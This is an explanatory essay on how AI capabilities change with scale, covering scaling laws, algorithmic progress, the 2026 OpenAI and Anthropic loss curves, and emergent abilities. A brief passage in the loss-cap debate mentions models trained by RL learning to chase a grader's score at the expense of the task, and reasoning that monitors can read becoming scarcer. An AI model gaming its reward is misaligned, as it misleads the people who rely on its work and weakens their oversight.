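# How the Effects of AI Change with Scale, and What This Means for Forecasting

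## What grows when an AI system is scaled up

Scaling up an AI system means training a larger model on more data with more computation, while keeping the design nearly the same. The best-known early case is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two now-obsolete language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's architecture as the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers draw only on nearby words.

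GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, an ability that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls "mostly absent" in GPT-2. For example, a user can paste in 64 Romanian sentences, each followed by its English version, then one more Romanian sentence, and the model continues the text. The model itself does not change. Brown and colleagues ran this test on eight models of different sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same mixture of text. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

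| Parameters | BLEU, Romanian to English |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.25 |
| 350 million | 20.7 |
| 760 million | 25.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 29.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 33.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 34.8 |
| 13 billion | 37.0 |
| 175 billion | 39.5 |

The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, cannot translate at all. The 350-million-parameter model conveys the gist, and the largest scores within half a point of the best system trained specifically for translation. The gains are very uneven. Going from 125 to 350 million parameters adds nearly half of the final score, while the last step, a thirteenfold increase in size, adds 2.5 points.

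The table also includes a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which is slightly smaller than GPT-2 but still scores 29.2. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text down to English, whereas 7% of GPT-3's was in other languages, so some of the difference in their translation scores must come from the training text. The comparison among the eight GPT-3 models is cleaner, and there the improvement comes from size. Size does not help on every task, and on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest model did no better than chance.

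### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, which are random at the start of training, determine which function it is. The training program takes a stretch of real text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the true token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the trained model picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Nobody programmed GPT-3 to translate, but when it is given 64 sentences paired with their English translations, followed by a new sentence, an English translation of that sentence is the most probable continuation.

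The training recipe consists of the architecture, the objective (here, predicting the next token) and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. It doesn't specify the size of the training run, but in practice some settings change with size because large models train well under different settings from small ones. Across the eight GPT-3 models, Brown and colleagues raised the amount of text per adjustment from 0.5 to 3.2 million tokens as the models grew, and cut the size of each adjustment to a tenth.

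Three quantities describe the scale of training: the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and the compute *C*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6*ND*. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the same amount as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is a million billion operations a second for about ten years.

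### What more training buys

Developers track a training run by its loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

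Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this expression to their final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

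*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because language is not fully predictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which name a novelist will give to the next character. The fitted value of *E* is 1.69. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters to imitate the process that produces text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. With the fitted values (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), doubling the parameters reduces A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces B/D^β by about 18%.

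Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to show that developers had been increasing model size too much relative to training data. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was accordingly trained on just 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a parameter penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, so most of its avoidable error came from too little training data. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Scaling therefore can't be measured by model size alone,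 because a model can get smaller while its training data grows.

On this curve, each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. If a developer always divides compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the avoidable loss (everything above *E*) shrinks as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 takes about 6.5 times the compute. Going from 0.3 to 0.2 takes a further factor of about 14, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 takes a further factor of about 90.

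This curve shows diminishing returns in loss, but the formula contains no term for the quality of what people use, such as translations and computer programs. The loss of the eight GPT-3 models fell smoothly, with only slight departures from a power law, while their Romanian translations went from useless to usable from one model size to the next.

The formula is also less exact than its decimals suggest. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits results from six models of one family and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two, enough to ruin any long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a bend in their data, with very small models giving a different best size from larger ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula predicted the loss of large runs from small ones poorly, and did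 worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula is still a good guide to the shape of the curve and to how to divide a budget, but it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later stages that turn the model into a product.

### Training a model and using it

Everything so far concerns how one model is made. A finished model is a file, so its owner can copy it and run many copies at once, for as long as they have power. The scale of use is how many copies run, for how long and for how many people. It can grow a thousandfold without any change to the model.

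Developers pay the large cost of training a model only once, and each page it then produces costs little, which favours heavy use. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, about a third of what training takes, so the compute that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens would be enough for it to process about 900 billion more. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that generating a hundred pages with GPT-3 uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

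Developers trade model size against the amount of training data. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects millions of users also cares what each answer costs. van Duijn and colleagues cite LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If the Chinchilla formula held that far outside the range of its data, such a model would reach a loss of about 1.95, almost the same as Chinchilla's, with about 20% more training compute and roughly a ninth of the running cost. The figure is only illustrative because the two models were trained on different text, but training a smaller model on more data does bring it closer to a larger one. The parameter count of a modern model is therefore a poor guide to how much training went into it.

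Any claim about what "more AI" will do depends on which of the two scales is meant. A better model may manage a task that its predecessor could not, while a million copies of an unchanged model may alter a profession without any new abilities.

### When more becomes different

Physicists debated the general question long before large language models existed. In *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same few laws, but denied that knowing them is enough to work out what large collections of particles will do. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear". He was arguing against colleagues who considered only the search for fundamental laws to be fundamental science.

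His simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier again, and nobody had observed it flip. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it stays left- or right-handed. The same laws govern all four molecules, but the sugar has a fixed handedness that ammonia lacks.

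Anderson's other example bears more directly on prediction. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, thirty years before anyone did. AI seems similar, because engineers wrote the training recipe and know it completely, but this did not tell them in advance what a model with 175 billion parameters would be able to do. Anderson allowed, though, that there may be no useful parallel between the way complexity arises in simple physical systems and the way it arises in biology or culture. His essay is a reason to take seriously the possibility that knowing how an AI system is trained is not enough to predict what it can do, but the evidence has to come from AI itself.

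People usually call such changes emergence, but they use the word loosely. Some machine-learning researchers define emergence as any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, and a phase transition as emergence in which the change is sharp.

A lump of uranium changes its behavior abruptly at a certain size. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape through the surface. In a small lump, most of them escape and the reaction dies out. As the lump grows, each splitting causes more new ones on average, and once that average passes one, the reaction sustains itself and can run away. Economic specialization develops gradually. In a small population, almost everyone has to farm or hunt. Larger and denser communities produce enough food to free some people for other work, at first a few and eventually most. A city of surgeons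 and bookkeepers differs in kind from a village of farmers, as a chain reaction does from an inert lump of metal, but there is no single point in the population's growth at which the village becomes the city.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to computer science, defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. According to the review, nobody has established whether emergence must also be discontinuous or unpredictable. The two examples support this view. Specialization is new but not sudden. The runaway reaction is sudden, but a physicist can calculate where it will begin by measuring how neutrons multiply in smaller lumps, though not by merely watching those lumps.

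As an AI system is scaled up, compute rises smoothly and loss falls smoothly with it. The effects are harder to establish, and researchers still dispute whether some apparent jumps in ability are real changes in the models or results of how they were tested. The first question, then, is whether more of the same technology has effects of a different kind, either because the model is better or because so many copies of it are at work. If it does, the second question is what a forecaster can learn about a large system from a small or weak one, and what they would have to measure in the smaller or weaker system to learn it.

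## How much of the progress comes from scale alone

The eight GPT-3 models shared one training recipe, so the differences in their scores show the effect of size. GPT-2 and the models of late 2026 cannot be compared as cleanly. Developers used far more data and compute for the newer models, but they also changed the recipe over those seven years, and some of the progress must come from those changes.

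### What stayed and what changed

Leading models still begin as GPT-2 did, as transformers trained to predict the next token. A transformer is a network in which each token draws directly on the tokens before it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the many other methods now in use as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

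Much around that core is new. Training sets are larger, and developers select them more carefully. LLaMA-3 8B, a small model, learned from more than a thousand times as much text as GPT-2. Engineers have replaced parts of the transformer, such as how it represents word order. Many engineers also use a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The biggest change comes after pretraining. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text. Developers now also train the pretrained model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. RL can teach a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

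### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Researchers measure progress in pretraining methods by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of that gain by rebuilding older methods and testing them against newer ones.

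Researchers express the improvement from a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If the new method with compute *C*/*f* reaches the same loss as the old method with compute *C*, the gain is *f*. Earlier work mostly treated *f* as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with *C*.

Researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions. These included the encoding of word order, the normalization that keeps signals within range between layers, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model based on its errors. Each of these changes was worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains since the pre-transformer era multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

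The team then compared two whole designs, the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at a range of sizes. The LSTM, which was standard before the transformer appeared in 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and calculated the avoidable loss by subtracting an assumed floor of 1.9 from each model's loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

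The gap widens because the two designs have different exponents. If a transformer's avoidable loss ℓ falls as C^(−p), the compute it needs to reach ℓ grows as ℓ^(−1/p). For an LSTM with a smaller exponent *q*, the ratio of the two compute bills is

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto \ell^{-(1/q \,-\, 1/p)}$$

which rises without limit as ℓ falls. Suppose that ten times the compute removes 20% of the transformer's avoidable loss, which is close to what the team measured, and 15% of the LSTM's. Halving the avoidable loss then takes about 1,300 times the compute for the transformer and about 18,000 times for the LSTM, so the gap grows 14-fold with every halving. By contrast, a transformer with its 2017-era parts had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the later refinements help about equally at every size.

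Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of a large training run in 2023, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The move to the transformer contributes a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and data by the Chinchilla rule instead of OpenAI's earlier one contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten counts the same, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain, and the benefit of both depends on scale.

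A laboratory that tries out ideas on small models can therefore undervalue the best of them. The advantage of the Chinchilla rule, for example, was hard to see at small scale. OpenAI's researchers derived the earlier rule in 2020 largely from small models, and within the range they tested, the two rules are about equally efficient. The earlier rule proved inefficient only in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the standard at small scale and better at large scale, so a developer would discard them at the first test. They also estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run, all the progress in algorithms since the LSTM could amount to a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they give for ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

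The estimate of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. GPT-3 is about 6,000 times larger than the largest transformer in the experiments, so a small error in an exponent could produce a large error in the estimate. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, though the multipliers are less certain. Few researchers have studied how to scale an LSTM well, so better settings might bring it closer to the transformer. The team did not test improvements in training data, and it considers published estimates of their effect very uncertain. Its analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

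How fast algorithms appear to improve also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer. Nobody invents anything after the first year, so the apparent progress comes entirely from using more compute on a design that makes better use of it than an LSTM does.

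### OpenAI's loss curve

Leading companies rarely publish their models' losses, so until recently outsiders could study these questions only on small or open models. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Code is more predictable than prose, which helps explain why these losses are below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for general text.

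Pachocki proposed that the industry use loss as a shared measure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarizes the reasons. Loss condenses broad ability into one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before they begin RL, which may carry its own risks. Companies could agree on "common limits" based partly on loss, each promising not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

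*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as their predictions improved and their loss fell. It also reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of progress in the algorithms for training AI as early as 2027. But the curve shows only how loss and ability moved together in the past. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

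Loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

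Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have put more and more code into their training data, so recent models may predict code much better without having improved as much at everything else. The sample was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. In addition, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the raw figures understate how much its models improved at that point, and the flat stretch of the curve is partly a result of the new tokenizer.

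The bend may also be real but specific to OpenAI. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If so, the steep section is a one-time catch-up, and a forecaster who extrapolated from it would overestimate future progress.

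Loss figures that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two weeks after OpenAI's lend this reading some support. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own data and units. The shapes of the curves can still be compared. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model brought it to 0.225 by November 2026, a rate of about 0.043 a year. The rate therefore roughly doubled, while OpenAI's changed sevenfold. A discovery shared by the whole industry should have steepened both curves to a similar degree, although different test data could account for some of the difference.

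### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's figures came with a reply to Pachocki from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it does not measure what RL adds. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reproduces the figures.

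| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI improved on GPT-4o in two ways. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a lower loss, and it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 predicted text no better or barely better than GPT-4o, but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models also improved without a lower loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

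The table also shows that the gain in ability from a given fall in loss varies. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but the score rose by only 27, even though OpenAI had continued to improve its post-training. METR's November analysis found the same mismatch across the whole series. According to 机器之心, the analysis estimated the acceleration in loss at four to ten times and found no comparable acceleration in ECI.

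Part of the mismatch may come from the index. A statistical model of benchmark results sets the spacing of its points, so ten points near 130 do not necessarily represent as much improvement as ten points near 170. As another explanation, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas on a benchmark the model can write a long answer, so a model can become much better at single predictions but improve less at long answers. The hypothesis appeared in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

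The history of the index points to RL. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the ECI, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both changes, which would mean Anthropic adopted it later. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't rule out other changes that each company made in the same months. Some observers instead attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents that speed up research.

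### The argument over a limit

Kaplan's other objections concern what would happen if companies had to keep their loss above an agreed line. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second objective beside next-token prediction. Either could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, and since customers don't pay for a low loss, the developer would give up almost nothing. To score worse on an index like the ECI, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie.

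In an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, even though the model could be brilliant in every other respect. This example comes from a footnote in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026), whose main result is more directly relevant to the debate.

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier RL. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks with automatic grading), and a grading mistake in even one can teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of the task. Kaplan also offers some early evidence that larger pretrained models respond better to alignment training. Pachocki's side counters with an OpenAI finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without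 writing out their reasoning, which leaves less to read for people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Kaplan accepts the point but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after post-training, including an index like the ECI and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only his first objection matters for explaining progress. Pachocki can be right that pretraining supplies most of the raw ability, and Kaplan can still be right that loss is a poor guide to the finished product, because RL determines how much of that ability a user gets.

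### How much improves at a fixed loss

Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so an outsider can't measure both loss and ability for them on equal terms. Ivanov could do so for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured how well the pretrained model underlying each one predicted text that was too recent for any of them to have seen. He corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that gives the ECI score as a function of this loss and the release date:

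$$\text{ECI} \approx a + b \cdot \text{loss} + c \cdot \text{date}$$

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain in score among models that predict text equally well, was estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ability at a fixed loss thus improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but the sample is only 19 models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, because it did not fit on his machine.

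His data also reduce the doubt about measuring loss on code, but don't remove it. He used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), and the choice made little difference to the result. However, individual data sets agreed with one another less consistently than the mixtures did, and OpenAI's curve is based on one small sample from a single company's code.

If the result applied to the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Companies under a cap would put their effort into post-training, and ability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it did when they were also free to lower loss. The few closed models with published figures improved faster even without a cap. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the score rose at a rate of about 16 points a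 year with no change in loss. Between GPT-4o and o3, which were released eleven months apart, the rate was about 24 points a year. Those models date from the period when companies first adopted large-scale RL, while Ivanov's sample begins after the first reasoning models had appeared, so the closed companies may have had a one-time gain. Neither set of figures gives a reliable rate for closed models in 2027.

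The other half of the open-weight gain, the part that goes with lower loss, is not all due to scale either. A model can reach a lower loss because its developer used more compute, better data or a more efficient architecture. Ivanov's formula does not distinguish between these causes, and neither do the two companies' curves, which plot loss against date rather than compute.

### Whether it is the same technology

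For pretraining up to 2023, "the same technology with more scale" is a fair description. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute used in training runs grew ten-million-fold, or seven orders of magnitude, over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues credit better algorithms with a factor of 3,360, or about three and a half orders. By this rough calculation, more compute accounts for two-thirds of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. But only a factor of about 20 in the algorithmic gain would have been available to someone training at 10¹⁶ operations. Crediting the rest to scale raises its share to nearly nine-tenths. Both answers are defensible because the transformer and the extra compute each made the other more valuable, so their contributions cannot be fully separated.

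Kaplan gives a different account of more recent years. He holds that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in ability, and that total training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, or at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found small gains from refinements since 2017, but this need not contradict Kaplan. They tested published changes to the architecture and training procedure, while his claim also covers work they did not test, such as better data and methods that companies have not published.

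For finished models since 2024, the description leaves out too much. A forecaster in 2024 who knew the loss of every future OpenAI model, and assumed that lower loss meant greater ability, would have wrongly ranked o3 below GPT-4.5. RL on long reasoning was a new stage of training, and according to one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. RL also takes a lot of compute, so scale still matters, but developers are now scaling both pretraining and RL.

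## How steady gains in prediction can produce sudden abilities

A model's loss averages its errors over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases from several families of models. They define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. As training compute increases, scores on a task that tests such an ability stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes, then climb well above it. The definition became popular, and McKenzie counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper.

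| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
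| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

For example, GPT-3 models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes these figures from an earlier survey.

The last row of the table covers the word-meaning test on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Their diagnosis of a permanent weakness was plausible but turned out to be wrong. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

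Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Scores rose smoothly with model size on 58 tasks and abruptly on 67. On 42 of those 67, the jump appeared only with PaLM. No model beat guessing on another 45 tasks, which included short Python programs, multi-step arithmetic and finding checkmate in one move. The other 40 fitted none of these patterns, and on most of them models beat guessing but did not improve with size. No type of task stood out as especially prone to jumps, and scores jumped less often on arithmetic tasks than on analogies.

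The same ability could appear at different model sizes. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had not, although both were larger and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes in architecture may explain this. The thresholds in their table therefore depend on how a model was built and trained, as well as on the ability.

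### What strict scoring does to a smooth curve

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is *k* tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent of one another. The probability that the whole answer is right is

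$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k$$

| Length of answer | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 tokens | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

When a good model becomes slightly more accurate on single tokens, it can go from useless to reliable on a test that accepts only flawless 100-token answers.

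The formula also connects the score to loss. The loss on a token is ℓ = −ln *p*, so the share of flawless answers is *S* = e^(−*k*ℓ), and the loss on a whole answer is −ln *S*. For GPT-3's three-digit sums, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 per answer. Between the two smaller models, compute rose 1.9-fold and the loss per answer fell 1.8-fold. Between the two larger ones, compute rose 13.6-fold and the loss fell 11.3-fold. Both steps fit the same power law, with the loss falling as compute to the power of about −0.92. Extending the line from the two smaller models gives a score of about 79% for the largest, although rounding in the 1% and the 8% means the result could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The calculation treats all sums as equally hard and was made after the results were known, but it fits the scores without assuming a sudden change between 13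 and 175 billion parameters.

Strict scoring does not fully explain the sudden gain, because GPT-3 was improving at addition far faster than at prediction as a whole. On this power law, ten times the compute removes 88% of the loss on sums but only about 30% of the avoidable loss on general text. A forecaster who had only the overall loss could not have worked out the 80%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their idea on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could then use. When they counted only perfect answers to arithmetic problems, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with size. They also generated more test problems, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a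 hundred. On the larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance.

Their survey of BIG-Bench supported the same conclusion. Over 92% of the emergent cases came from two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The second gives a full point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The team also produced a sudden jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

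Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because performance on three tasks still jumped under measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU. But BLEU is a poor test of this, because it depends on matching runs of up to four tokens. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. The same doubt applies to GPT-3's Romanian translations, because their jump from 1.25 to 20.7 between the two smallest models was also measured in BLEU.

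### When only a perfect answer will do

A smoother score makes progress easier to follow, and perhaps easier to predict, but it may not measure what a user needs. An account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, and a single wrong character can stop a program from running. At *p* = 0.99, a person has to find and repair mistakes in 63 of every hundred 100-token answers, compared with only about ten at 0.999. A rise of less than one percentage point in accuracy per token therefore cuts the number of answers that need repair by about five-sixths. For such tasks the jump in usefulness is real, whatever its cause. For tasks such as rough translation, where the reader benefits from every small improvement, the smooth score is a better measure of usefulness.

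Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model depends on what people want, and they know of no study of whether human judgments of quality also have thresholds. They do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

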